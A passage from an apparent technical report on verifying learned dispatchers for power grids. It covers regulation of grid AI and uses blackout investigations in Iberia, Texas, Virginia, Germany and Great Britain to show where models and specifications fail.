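A short program can check every request against these terms, which makes them one of the clearest written specifications in any of these trials. But they do not guarantee that the data centre will deliver the cut. An executive at Portland General Electric, an Oregon utility, doubted that ordinary bill credits are large enough to make operators slow down profitable computing. In the utility's own trial with Emerald AI, a data centre cut its demand by 20 per cent in response to the utility's signals, again in simulated emergencies.

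Silicon Valley Power, which serves 58 data centres in California, will also start with simulated events. It insists on full control of a breaker that can disconnect a data centre if the software fails. Anuja Ratnayake of EPRI objects that sudden disconnection could damage sensitive hardware, and that disconnecting a gigawatt-scale data centre would create other problems for the grid. Losing 1 GW of demand raises the frequency as fast as losing a 1 GW plant lowers it. The breaker is a reliable fallback for a small site, but operators must plan for its use at a very large one as a contingency.

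### Missing measurements in a German town

Many of the devices that software could coordinate, such as solar panels, car chargers and heat pumps, connect to low-voltage grids that operators can barely monitor. Stadtwerk am See, a utility on Lake Constance, developed prototype AI controllers for these grids with three research partners. According to NS Energy, the team used data from an industrial estate in Friedrichshafen and successfully controlled the grid in simulation.

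The project required many new meters. In much of Germany, distribution operators know little about the state of individual lines. The researcher Manuela Linke regards data collection and IT security as bigger obstacles than algorithm quality. Some algorithms also need retraining whenever the grid's layout changes.

A single street shows why the meters matter. Solar panels that export power $P$ through a cable of resistance $R$ raise the voltage $V$ at their end by approximately

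$$\frac{\Delta V}{V}\approx\frac{RP}{V^2}.$$

At 400 volts, solar panels exporting 50 kW through 0.2 ohms of cable raise the voltage by about 6 per cent. If the panels are close to the transformer, with 0.02 ohms between them, the rise is 0.6 per cent. If the voltage at the transformer is already 5 per cent above nominal, only the first case exceeds the usual European limit of 10 per cent. A meter at the transformer gives nearly the same power reading in both cases. Without meters further along the cable, a verifier would have to assume the worst case and curtail solar power that is usually harmless.

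### Audit trails, liability and certification

Operators must be able to explain their decisions after something goes wrong. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, published on 22 October 2026, Wilden (2026) quoted an expert who said that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". This is one person's judgement, not a survey finding. The month before, New York's regulator had ordered the state's utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, along with their policies for managing them, because the extent of those uses was unclear.

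Conventional dispatch decisions are easy to audit. An engineer can rerun the optimisation from the saved inputs, get the same answer, and trace it to the limits, as the limit on line 1-2 explained the use of the expensive generator in the three-bus example. An engineer can also rerun a neural network if the utility has kept the inputs and the exact version of the model, but cannot find a comparable reason in its weights. If an agent looks up documents and calls other programs, the utility needs a record of each step. A run-time filter can provide part of the record by logging each proposal it rejects and the limit that the proposal would have broken.

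Liability makes operators more cautious. US law allows penalties of more than $1 million a day for each violation of a mandatory reliability standard, and the utility is liable regardless of which program made the recommendation. Shareholders also pay for the tool if a state regulator refuses to let the utility recover its cost from customers. Colman (2026) reported in *AI could make power grid more efficient — if utilities can persuade regulators* that advocates of the technology say years of such rejections have discouraged utilities from pursuing new tools.

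NERC requires the operators who run the North American grid in real time to pass a certification exam, but nobody has settled what an equivalent exam for a learned dispatcher should contain. Old equipment is another obstacle. Sean Burri, an engineer at Dominion Energy, wrote in a personal capacity that many utilities still use supervisory control systems too old to handle the fast data that modern analysis needs.

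### The rules in North America and Europe

In a 2024 white paper, NERC treated AI in real-time operations as support for human operators. The paper is not binding, but the mandatory standards apply to the operator's decisions, whatever software helped to make them. A transmission operator that followed a learned dispatcher's advice would therefore still have to make the same half-hourly assessments. Cybersecurity standards may have a more direct effect. According to an article in Utility Dive, utilities that use AI to monitor their networks under a new NERC standard, CIP-015-1, will be in violation if they cannot explain the AI's determinations to auditors. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has also published non-binding principles for AI in industrial control systems, which Wills summarises in *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*.

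The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is binding and classes AI as high-risk when it is intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document its design, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and make it appropriately accurate and robust. For this category, the provider assesses its own compliance, without an outside body. The grid operator that uses the system must assign trained people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider must report it within two days of finding out.

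These duties were to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the *National Law Review* reported that month. The Act generally exempts systems already in service on the starting date unless their design later changes significantly, so an operator that deploys a tool before December 2027 may avoid the duties for years.

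It is unclear whether a learned dispatcher counts as a safety component. The preamble to the 2024 Act describes such components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A grid cannot function without dispatch, so a provider could argue that a learned dispatcher falls outside the category. A learned run-time filter, whose only purpose is protection, fits the description much better. On this reading, the Act would regulate the filter more strictly than the dispatcher. However, the Act's formal definition also includes components whose failure endangers health or property, and a regulator could use it to classify the dispatcher as a safety component.

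### Proofs in deployed systems

No operator discussed here has published a formal proof about the learned part of a system it uses. CAISO relies on reviewers and citations, TenneT on operators who choose among suggestions, Swissgrid on staff who check the automatic activations, and Emerald AI on contractual limits. Where conventional software enforces a range or reruns the power flow, these mathematical checks contribute to safety by constraining the model's output, but they don't prove anything about its internal behavior.

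The regulations do not require such proofs either. Under the AI Act, a provider could offer a certified worst-case violation or test results as evidence of robustness. The certificates that Giraud and colleagues obtained for AC dispatchers would be weak evidence, because they do not rule out large violations and do not cover outages.

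## What blackout investigations show about the physics model

Certificates, filters and simulation tests all rely on a model of the grid without testing it. After a blackout, investigators can compare such a model with recordings of a real grid under stress that nobody would deliberately create.

Engineers can accurately model steady power flows on a known network. The power flow equations are ordinary circuit laws, utilities know the length and material of their lines, and a state estimator compares the model with thousands of meter readings every few minutes, so a wrong line impedance tends to show up soon. Relays, inverter controls, motors and the damping of oscillations matter mainly during disturbances, so errors in their database entries can go unnoticed for years. Operators cannot monitor most rooftop solar panels.

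### The western breakup of 1996

On the hot afternoon of 10 August 1996, several heavily loaded lines in the US Pacific Northwest sagged into trees. Generators at a dam on the Columbia River then tripped, and power began to swing back and forth between the Northwest and California. The swings grew for about a minute, until the western North American grid broke into four islands and about 7.5 million customers lost power.

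*Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) compares recordings of the outage with a simulation. The simulation used the models that planners across the WSCC, the regional reliability council, were using at the time. In it, the power swings died away and the grid stayed intact. Engineers could reproduce the recordings only after they changed the models of a long direct-current link, of the governors that control turbine output, and of customers' loads, which include many motors.

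Modest errors of this kind can turn a stable grid into an unstable one. If a swing has frequency $f$ and damping ratio $\zeta$, its size after time $t$ is roughly

$$A(t)=A_0\,e^{-2\pi\zeta f t}.$$

At 0.25 Hz, a swing with a damping ratio of 2 per cent shrinks to 15 per cent of its original size within a minute, while one with a ratio of minus 2 per cent grows more than sixfold. An error-free stability proof based on the planners' models could still have certified the grid that broke apart as stable.

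### Solar plants near Odessa

On 9 May 2021, a short circuit occurred at a gas-fired plant near Odessa, in west Texas. Protection cleared it normally, but solar plants over a wide area cut their output by about 1,100 MW. On 4 June 2022, the Texas grid lost 2,555 MW of generation, including about 1,700 MW of solar, after another fault in the area. NERC and the Texas Reliability Entity, which enforces NERC's standards in the state, investigated both events. They found that inverters had cut their output or disconnected to protect themselves, some because of high current or voltage and others because they lost track of the grid's phase angle. The 2022 loss was close to the largest that the Texas grid is planned to withstand.

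A contingency list would include the loss of the gas plant, but not normally its loss together with a dozen solar plants, because each solar plant is modeled as staying connected. Engineers had studied the plants before they joined the grid but had not predicted the losses. Some of the models did not match the equipment on site. Standard stability programs also average voltages and currents over a whole cycle, about 17 milliseconds at 60 Hz, while an inverter can shut down within a few milliseconds in response to the waveform. More detailed programs can simulate the waveform, but they take far more computing time and still need the manufacturer's true settings.

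### Two oscillations on 28 April 2025

The blackout that prompted Dalrymple's 2025 essay cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, appointed 49 experts to investigate, and they published their final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the event the most severe blackout on the European grid in over 20 years and the first of its kind.

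Conditions looked normal that morning, with Spain exporting about 5 GW and solar and wind output typical for the season, according to the trade magazine POWER's summary of the final report. Between 12:03 and 12:08, power and voltage oscillated at 0.63 Hz, mainly within the Iberian Peninsula. The panel traced this oscillation to power converters in one area of southern Spain. From 12:19 to 12:22, the whole peninsula oscillated against the rest of the continent at 0.2 Hz, a mode that European operators already knew about.

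Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, puts the damping of both oscillations at about 1 per cent, while a Spanish operating procedure requires 5 per cent. He found that the slower oscillation made the exchange with France vary by 1,480 MW from peak to peak. Luis Rouco is an engineering professor at Comillas university in Madrid, and two of Spain's largest utilities, Endesa and Iberdrola, commissioned his study.

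The Spanish and French operators reduced exports and reconnected lines within Spain, which damped the swings but raised the voltage. A high-voltage line produces reactive power because it acts as a capacitor, and it consumes reactive power in proportion to the square of the current. With susceptance $b$, reactance $X$ and power flow $P$, the net amount it adds to the grid is roughly

$$Q\approx bV^2-\frac{XP^2}{V^2}.$$

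A typical 100 km line at 400 kV produces about 64 Mvar of reactive power. It also consumes about 68 Mvar when it carries 600 MW, but only about 17 Mvar at 300 MW. Halving the load from 600 MW therefore changes the line from consuming a net 4 Mvar or so to supplying a net 47 Mvar or so. Reconnecting an idle line adds about 64 Mvar.

Red Eléctrica, the Spanish transmission operator, had taken many of these lines out of service to keep the voltage down. Rouco calculates that at 9:00 about 35 per cent of the 400 kV network in central and southern Spain was disconnected, most of it for voltage control. By his count, Red Eléctrica reconnected 11 lines between 12:00 and 12:30. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, when the voltage dipped during the oscillations.

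### The loss of 2.5 GW in 78 seconds

At 12:32:00 the oscillations had subsided and the 400 kV grid was below 420 kV. The table gives the panel's sequence from then on.

| Time | Event | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output | About 500 MW |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Small wind and solar units ramp down or disconnect | 208 MW |
| Same period | Net load on distribution grids rises | About 317 MW |
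| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz trip | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants trip in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France opens | |

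The panel's total of more than 2.5 GW in about 78 seconds consists of 2,010 MW from the three groups of trips and 500 MW by which large plants deliberately reduced their output. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reported that Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the panel, told journalists the system was beyond saving at 12:33:18. The Spanish government's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025) records zero voltage across the peninsula at 12:33:30.

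Under Spanish rules, most wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed proportional to their active power regardless of voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 Mvar for each megawatt it generates. The 500 MW reduction could therefore have removed up to 100 Mvar of absorption from a grid that already had too much reactive power. Each plant that tripped also removed absorption, so the voltage rose further and more plants tripped.

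Several large conventional plants, which did have a duty to control voltage, met their reactive power targets less than 75 per cent of the time. According to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), another study that Iberdrola and Endesa sponsored, a plant complied if 75 per cent of its five-minute samples in each hour were adequate. A plant could therefore miss its target for 15 minutes in every hour and still comply. The 78 seconds could fall entirely between two samples.

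At 12:32, about 58 per cent of the shunt reactor capacity in Spain was connected, according to ENTSO-E's briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). Red Eléctrica's operators switched the reactors by hand and could not connect the rest in time.

Many plants disconnected at voltages that the rules required them to withstand. Some had relay thresholds set too low, and others tripped instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. The Granada transformer tripped when the 400 kV side was at only 417.9 kV, according to *The Iberian Blackout* (2025). EPRI attributes this to the voltage rising too fast for transformers to compensate. Transformers adjust their ratio in steps, with delays to avoid constant switching, and in places the 400 kV grid rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds. If the ratio does not change in that time, the 220 kV side rises by about 8 kV, enough to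 take it from a normal level to its 245 kV limit.

Rooftop solar added to the problem. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed that small systems tripped as the transmission voltage rose, which explains part of the increase in net load. Neither the transmission operator nor the distribution companies could monitor most of these systems. pv magazine reported that distribution companies had no actual production data for generators below 1 MW.

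The emergency plans in both countries worked as designed, but they covered only frequency. They disconnect customers when the frequency falls, which is the right response to a shortage of generation but also reduces the load on the lines and can raise the voltage further. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) distinguishes the local voltage failure that started the losses in south-western Spain from the frequency disturbance that finally split the peninsula from France.

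### Whether the grid met the N-1 criterion

Red Eléctrica (2025) concluded that the grid was within acceptable voltage and frequency limits before 12:03 and that the cumulative events afterwards "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". The simplified root-cause tree in ENTSO-E's slides does not include a breach of N-1. The panel also describes the voltage rise caused by damping the oscillations as still within the operational range.

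The loss of the Granada transformer, however, was a standard single contingency. Nineteen seconds later the plants near Badajoz tripped, without any short circuit or independent failure on the transmission grid. The grid was therefore insecure at 12:32:56 under the EU guideline's N-1 rule, although other plants were already pushing the voltage up and the transformer was only part of the cause.

A standard contingency analysis would probably have missed this, because it does not simulate further plants being tripped by their own relays. The 78 seconds could also fall entirely between two of the mandatory quarter-hourly checks.

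Rouco points to another Spanish requirement, that the grid must withstand the loss of 3,000 MW of generation after a short circuit lasting 250 milliseconds. By his count, only 1,635 MW had been lost after the third group of trips. The panel's figure is 2,010 MW, also well below 3,000. Both figures support the utilities' view that the grid was weaker than it should have been. But engineers normally use such a rule to size reserves against a fall in frequency, and losing several plants that were holding down the voltage in one region is a different test.

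EPRI notes that the public rules set no detailed limits for voltage before and after a contingency, no requirement for reactive power reserves and no limit on how quickly voltage may change. Without them, nobody could properly check N-1 security for voltage.

### How well simulations reproduced the collapse

The panel's simulations showed that more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the energy stored in rotating machines, would not have kept the peninsula in step with the rest of Europe, because the generator trips weakened the connection too quickly. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) cites this finding against commentators who blamed a lack of inertia.

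Reproducing the event is harder because the record has gaps. WattClarity's *Final Report released* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not identify why some generators tripped before the blackout, since their owners had no fault recordings. The clocks on some recorders did not agree closely enough to establish the order of events, and the panel's table may omit some trips. Phasor measurement units take synchronised readings many times a second, but according to Digital Substation there were too few of them to reconstruct the oscillations fully.

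Rouco rebuilt the state of the grid at 12:30 from data available to the utilities and then disconnected renewable plants step by step. The simulated voltages rose, as they did in reality. At a 400 kV substation in Carmona, near Seville, he estimated that the grid could lose 1,268 MW of generation before voltages rose uncontrollably. The margin would have been 2,964 MW if Red Eléctrica had not switched lines and reactors between 12:00 and 12:30. It would have been 2,758 MW with the plants that ran two days later, when five gas-fired units were connected in Andalusia.

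These margins depend on a reconstruction paid for by one side of a dispute. Reversing the switching also leaves out the oscillations it was meant to stop, which might have caused a separate problem. The simulation took the disconnections as inputs, so it tests how voltage responds to lost plants but not whether a model could have predicted which plants would trip.

*The Iberian Blackout* tries the missing step on a synthetic 2,000-bus grid, in which standard protection settings cause every trip. The grid differs from Spain's in its plants, loads and connections, so the test shows that the mechanism is plausible but does not validate a model of the peninsula. In one 60-second run, the most exposed plant ended at 1.0999996 times its nominal voltage, below its trip setting of 1.10 by a margin too small for any meter on a real grid to detect.

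### Red Eléctrica, the utilities and the blame

Red Eléctrica and the utilities agreed that the grid lacked voltage control but disagreed over who had failed to provide it. Red Eléctrica argued that its reactors had worked and could not replace the fast control that certain generators were required to provide. Rouco blamed a shortage of conventional plants with that capability in the south and centre, and argued that Red Eléctrica could have scheduled more of them. He quoted the Spanish government committee's finding that only 11 thermal units were connected at 12:30, fewer than on any other day that year. EPRI added that a generator had become unavailable the night before and nobody replaced it.

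The two claims are compatible, because a failure by one plant does more damage when fewer plants control the voltage. The panel found fault with both the grid operator and the generators. pv magazine reported that Red Eléctrica's operators could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power they asked for and what the plants supplied. With that information they could have called on more plants, and the generators might have supplied more if they had expected penalties.

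Renewable energy associations replied that the law had not allowed their plants to take part in voltage control (Strategic Energy, 2025). EPRI calls the fixed power factor rule nearly unique among grids with so much wind and solar.

The panel stated that it did not assign liability. Experts from the Austrian and Hungarian operators led it, so its work is more independent than any of the parties' own studies. However, its members included one expert from Red Eléctrica and three from CNMC, the Spanish regulator. CNMC also had a stake, because one of the disputed rules was its own interpretation of the voltage limits.

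### The 22 recommendations and the rules since

pv magazine counts 22 recommendations (Digital Substation counts 21) on voltage control, oscillations, disconnections, and defence and restoration. The panel wants plants to respond to voltage instead of keeping a fixed power factor, and operators to have enough reactive power and see it in real time. It wants all of Europe to run the 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV. Owners should review their protection settings, small generators should withstand higher voltages, and emergency plans should also cover fast rises in voltage. Investigators should have complete and consistent records after future incidents.

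On 12 June 2025, Spanish authorities updated Operational Procedure 7.4 so that renewable plants can provide voltage control, according to PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout*. Rouco reports that the minimum number of gas-fired units connected in Andalusia has also changed significantly since the blackout.

Enlit reported the panel's remark that technical rules can become outdated or ineffective, and this remark matters as much to specification writers as any single recommendation. The fixed power factor rule did little harm when wind and solar supplied a small share of power. A proof that a controller obeys the grid code would have remained valid even as their growth made the code unsafe.

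### What a verified dispatcher would have caught

Studies of neural network verification showed that no verifier has yet proved a learned dispatcher secure under N-1 and AC power flow. Suppose, though, that Red Eléctrica had used a dispatcher with such a proof that morning, and that the proof used the operator's own model and Spain's written limits.

Such a dispatcher could have done little after 12:32, because it acts about every five minutes and the collapse took 78 seconds. Earlier, while the oscillations lasted, it could have limited exports differently, but it could not have started the missing gas-fired plants, which operators had to commit the day before.

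The proof would also have used the wrong voltage limit. Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV grid, the 1.0875 times nominal permitted by the special clause in the EU guideline, while other European operators used a limit of 420 kV. According to EPRI, CNMC had interpreted the rules as allowing continuous operation at 435 kV, but ENTSO-E's slides say that such values may occur "on occasion". Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they were commissioned, so the grid could be within its legal limit at a voltage where older plants were allowed to disconnect.

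In a simple example, four plants share one part of a 400 kV grid, and each plant that disconnects raises the voltage by 5 kV. In the operator's model, all four stay connected up to 440 kV. If one plant fails when the voltage is 428 kV, the voltage rises to 433 kV, which is within the limit, so the verifier certifies the state as secure.

The relays at the three remaining plants are actually set at 432, 437 and 440 kV. At 433 kV the first plant trips, which raises the voltage to 438 kV. The second then trips, raising it to 443 kV, and the third trips as well. The proof is mathematically correct, but its model has the wrong relay settings for two of the plants.

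Accurate data does not remove the problem. Let every plant have a relay that acts at 435 kV, which the rules allowed for some plants, and let the grid start at 430 kV. One failure brings the voltage to exactly 435 kV, which the operating limit permits, and the other three plants trip lawfully. Here the specification is at fault. An engineer could repair it by adding a condition for every plant $i$ and every contingency $c$:

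$$V_i^{c}\le \overline V_i-m,$$

where $V_i^c$ is the voltage at the plant after the contingency, $\overline V_i$ is its trip setting and $m$ is a safety margin. A verifier that had both the operating limit and the connection rules could have found this conflict without any measurements from the grid. This is the strongest case for formal methods in the whole event, because engineers could have done that check years earlier, on paper.

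The table applies the same reasoning to the main failures.

| What went wrong | Where the fault lay | What a verified dispatcher with the operator's model would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limit as high as some plants' lawful trip voltage | Specification | Proved that voltages stay below an unsafe limit |
| Renewable plants absorbed less reactive power as output fell | Specification, through the grid code | Allowed for it if the model used AC power flow and the input domain included such swings |
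| Conventional plants missed their reactive power targets | Compliance, with a lenient rule | Missed it, because the model assumes that plants follow instructions |
| Plants tripped below the required voltage | Compliance | Missed it |
| Rooftop solar tripped | Model | Missed it |
| Poorly damped oscillations | Model, which covers only steady states | Missed them |
| Operators switched reactors by hand | Operating practice | Helped only if it could switch reactors itself |

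Compliance failures are the hardest for a proof to handle. The rule on staying connected was already numerical, but plants broke it without anyone noticing. To find such violations, someone has to inspect the relays or examine recordings from smaller disturbances. EPRI found that overvoltage had repeatedly disconnected plants and customers in Spain in previous years, which was a warning of this kind.

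The incident rules show how a precise specification can miss an event. European operators classify high voltage as an incident only if it exceeds 1.1 times nominal for more than 30 seconds. In Spain, voltage exceeded that level for 16 seconds before the collapse, according to the chapter reproduced in gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026). A run-time monitor using this definition would have raised no voltage alarm before the blackout.

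Reactor switching is the most promising task to automate. About 42 per cent of reactor capacity was unused when the voltage began to rise, and the Granada transformer tripped 57 seconds later. A relay that connects a reactor when the voltage crosses a threshold could have acted within that time, without machine learning. EPRI says such schemes are effective but rare in Spain. A learned controller might choose better among reactors, lines and plants, but its designers would have to show that it does not overcorrect, because operators had disconnected some of the reactors minutes earlier when the voltage was too low.

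An operator who distrusts the database can also cautiously assume that any plant may trip above 420 kV, and require voltages to stay below that level after every listed loss. In the four-plant example, the grid would have to start at 415 kV or lower, and the relay wrongly set at 432 kV would do no harm. This would require running more plants that can absorb reactive power, or buying equipment to do it. The 420 kV limit would still not have ruled out the Granada transformer trip, which happened with the 400 kV side at 417.9 kV.

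## Weather, demand, markets and simultaneous outages

Even with perfect power flow equations, a certified dispatcher's guarantee can fail if the loads, plant limits or outage list that engineers use in the proof are wrong. Errors in these inputs account for the terms $P(d\notin D)$ and $P(c\notin\mathcal C)$ in the bound on the guarantee's failure. Official reports on four events, in Texas, Virginia, Germany and Great Britain, give some idea of how large those errors can be.

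### How much of a year a proof covers

Giraud and colleagues, like Venzke's group before them, let each load vary between 60 and 100 per cent of a nominal value. Demand on Great Britain's transmission grid falls below about 20 GW on summer nights and rises above about 45 GW on cold winter evenings. If the top of the range is 45 GW, the bottom is 27 GW, so the proof does not cover the summer nights. A single range for the whole year would have to extend down to 44 per cent of the peak or lower.

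Total demand is the easier problem to fix. Two dispatchers, one certified from 16 to 27 GW and the other from 27 to 45 GW, would cover nearly every hour. But the certified range applies to each load separately, and individual loads vary far more than the total. A substation that serves homes with solar panels may draw 40 MW on a winter evening and send power back to the grid on a sunny Sunday in May, and no range of 60 to 100 per cent contains both.

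Maintenance also changes the network. California's operator reviews about 200 new requests a day to take transmission equipment out of service. Some never take effect and many are for later dates, but a proof that assumes a fixed set of lines would rarely stay valid for long. The 793-bus test grid has 913 versions with one branch out for repair and about 416,000 with two out. Chevalier's group made the state of each line an input to the proof, but only for a four-bus grid.

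### Texas, February 2021

In February 2021, cold weather reduced the maximum output of many power plants, which most dispatch proofs treat as a constant. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) reports that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had an average of 34,000 MW of generation out of service for more than two consecutive days, nearly half of its winter peak load of 69,871 MW. Across Texas and the south-central US, the cold affected 1,045 generating units between 8 and 20 February, according to Mayer Brown's *Making the Grid More Climate-Resilient* (2021), a law firm's summary of the same investigation.

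ERCOT ordered 20,000 MW of rolling blackouts to keep the rest of the grid running. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* (2021).

The assumption that plants break down independently failed. Suppose Texas had 200 plants of 500 MW, each out of service 5 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons. On average, 10 would be out. Losing 34,000 MW would mean 68 were out, almost 19 standard deviations above the average, which would effectively never happen if outages were independent. Cold weather hit all the plants at once, along with many of the gas facilities that supplied them.

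Allowing for the weather would not have been enough if engineers had relied on the design temperatures that owners stated for their generating units. FOX Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities* quotes the investigators' finding that 81 per cent of the freeze-related outages happened above the unit's stated design temperature. The units concerned had a combined capacity of about 63,000 MW.

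A check on load alone would have missed the emergency, because the load that ERCOT could still serve looked ordinary despite the loss of generation. Subtracting 20,000 MW from the winter peak leaves about 50,000 MW, or 71 per cent of the peak, which is well within a range of 60 to 100 per cent.

### Northern Virginia, July 2024

The N-1 constraints in earlier sections use the same load $d$ before and after each failure. On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load in Northern Virginia disconnected from the grid in response to a fault. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces the fault to a failed lightning arrester on a 230 kV line. Automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line three times from each end, which caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. Protection cleared each one correctly within 42 to 66 milliseconds.

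The voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of nominal during each fault. Data centres are built to survive such dips by switching to batteries, and many switch back when the voltage recovers. Some also count the dips and, typically after three within one minute, move to their backup supply until somebody reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load disconnected at that moment and did not return for hours. Neither the utility nor the data centres had made a mistake by their own rules. If the utility's equipment had waited another 45 seconds before the second round of attempts, the third dip would have fallen outside the one-minute window.

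Frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz and voltage to 7 per cent above nominal, and operators switched off capacitors to bring the voltage down. The grid came through easily, but its operators had not expected to lose so much demand. Planners had long prepared for sudden losses of generation but had little reason to prepare for equally large losses of demand.

NERC's *Incident Review Posted* (2026) describes crypto-mining sites that also cut their load during faults that protection cleared normally. The largest event so far came on 22 July 2026, when PJM's load fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW after a mechanical failure on another 230 kV line. Data centres with 2,970 MW of load disconnected first. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group with 1,099 MW to disconnect. The Iberian collapse had the same mechanism, with solar plants disconnecting instead of loads, although PJM restored the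 balance within nine minutes.

A specification can include such events by giving each contingency its own load:

$$|H^{c}(g^{c}-d^{c})|\le\bar f^{\,c}\qquad\text{for every } c\in\mathcal C.$$

Here $d^c$ is the load that remains after contingency $c$, and $g^c$ is the generation once plants have responded. To calculate $d^c$, an engineer must know the settings of equipment inside each customer's building. The inequality also covers only line flows, while the main effect in Virginia was on voltage.

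### Germany, June 2019

Operators also rely on market participants to buy as much power as they sell. In Germany, each supplier or trader has a balancing group, an account in which purchases and generation must match sales and consumption in every quarter-hour. If an account is short, the transmission operators fill the gap from their reserves and charge an imbalance price.

On 6, 12 and 25 June 2019, Germany's power shortfall exceeded the reserves that grid operators held. The operators bought more power on the exchange and imported power from other countries, and there was no blackout. In its written answer to parliament, *Gefährdung der Versorgungssicherheit durch Engpässe in der Stromerzeugung* (Bundesregierung, 2019), the German government said that there was enough generation at all times and that 7 GW of plants and flexible loads were still available on the market on 25 June.

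The four transmission operators' first analysis, *Systembilanzabweichung 06.06.19, 12.06.19, 25/26.06.19* (2019), names two causes, forecast errors and market prices. On 6 and 12 June a fast-moving thunderstorm front caused forecast errors, mostly for wind. On 25 June the forecasts were good, but the shortfall was still large. The operators estimated that on all three days power cost more on the exchange than the imbalance price, so traders had no financial reason to cover their positions. In its August answer, the government went further and said that forecast errors by renewable plants did not explain the shortfall on any of the three days.

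Quarter-hour prices on the exchange reached €1,300 per megawatt-hour. If the imbalance price was, for example, €300, a supplier 100 MW short for a quarter of an hour would pay €32,500 to buy the missing 25 megawatt-hours, or €7,500 to leave the gap to the operators. Plants that had sold power had the same incentive, since they could earn the high price without delivering. The operators therefore asked for an investigation into whether they had received the power they bought on the exchange.

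A rule meant to prevent this was too weak. It raised the imbalance price by half, with a minimum increase of €100, once the operators had activated 80 per cent of their main reserves. But the calculation left out emergency measures such as exchange purchases and help from abroad, so it did not reflect the full shortfall. The operators wanted those measures included.

The German energy regulator later found that Centrica, Danske Commodities and Statkraft had not properly kept their accounts in balance, and it ruled that companies may not register forecast energy that they do not have (Bundesnetzagentur, 2020). It had already found failures at two other companies. In *Market manipulation in the wholesale energy market* (2020), the regulator announced proceedings against three market participants on suspicion of manipulation, but it had not made a finding of manipulation.

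The failed assumption was that imbalances are random and partly cancel across hundreds of accounts. When one price spread gives every account holder the same reason to run short, the imbalances add up. A statistical model fitted to ordinary days would underestimate the shortfall, however much data it had.

### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a 400 kV line north of London. The operator held enough reserve to cover a loss of 1,000 MW. Great Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, describes the sequence of events in its *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020).

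| Time after the strike | Loss | Size (MW) | Running total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within about 1 second | Small generators sensitive to a jump in the voltage waveform | 150 | 150 |
| Within about 1 second | Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm | 737 | 887 |
| Within about 1 second | Steam unit at Little Barford gas plant | 244 | 1,131 |
| Over the next seconds | Small generators sensitive to fast frequency change | 350 to 430 | About 1,500 |
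| About 1 minute | A gas turbine at Little Barford | 210 | About 1,700 |
| Soon after | Further net loss as frequency reached 49 Hz | 200 | At least 1,990 |

The rows add up to slightly less than Ofgem's final total because they leave out changes the operator could not trace, which lowered the frequency as much as losing another 100 MW would have. When the frequency fell past 48.8 Hz, automatic equipment disconnected 892 MW of demand, cutting off 1.15 million customers. Supplies were back within 45 minutes.

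The wind farm and the steam unit together lost 981 MW, just inside the reserve, but the small generators raised the total to 1,131 MW. Many small generators had old relays that disconnect them when frequency changes faster than 0.125 Hz per second. By the formula $f_0\Delta P/2E$ from the first section, a loss of 1,131 MW exceeds that rate if the grid's rotating machines store less than about 226 gigawatt-seconds, while the planned-for loss of 1,000 MW exceeds it only below 200 gigawatt-seconds. A grid storing an amount between these values would stay within the relay limit after the planned-for loss, but would lose several hundred megawatts more after the actual loss, which was an eighth larger.

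Disconnecting customers also worked less well than the scheme's designers intended. It cut 892 MW of demand, but the load on the transmission grid fell by only 350 MW, probably because the same switches also disconnected about 550 MW of small generators. A model of the emergency scheme that left out those generators would overstate its effect by a factor of two and a half.

Ofgem found no failure by the operator that contributed to the outage, but it kept the operator's use of the security standard under review. The owners of the two large plants agreed to pay £4.5 million each. The assumption that a single fault removes at most one large source of power proved wrong. Any contingency list would include an event as ordinary as lightning on that line, but the list in use recorded the wrong consequences for it.

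### Uncertainty sets and chance constraints

Engineers can widen a guarantee by making the uncertain quantity part of the problem. On the three-bus grid, suppose that the forecast load is 180 MW, the forecast error $e$ has a standard deviation of 5 MW, and automatic reserves divide the error equally between the generators. If generator 1 plans to produce $x$ megawatts, security requires

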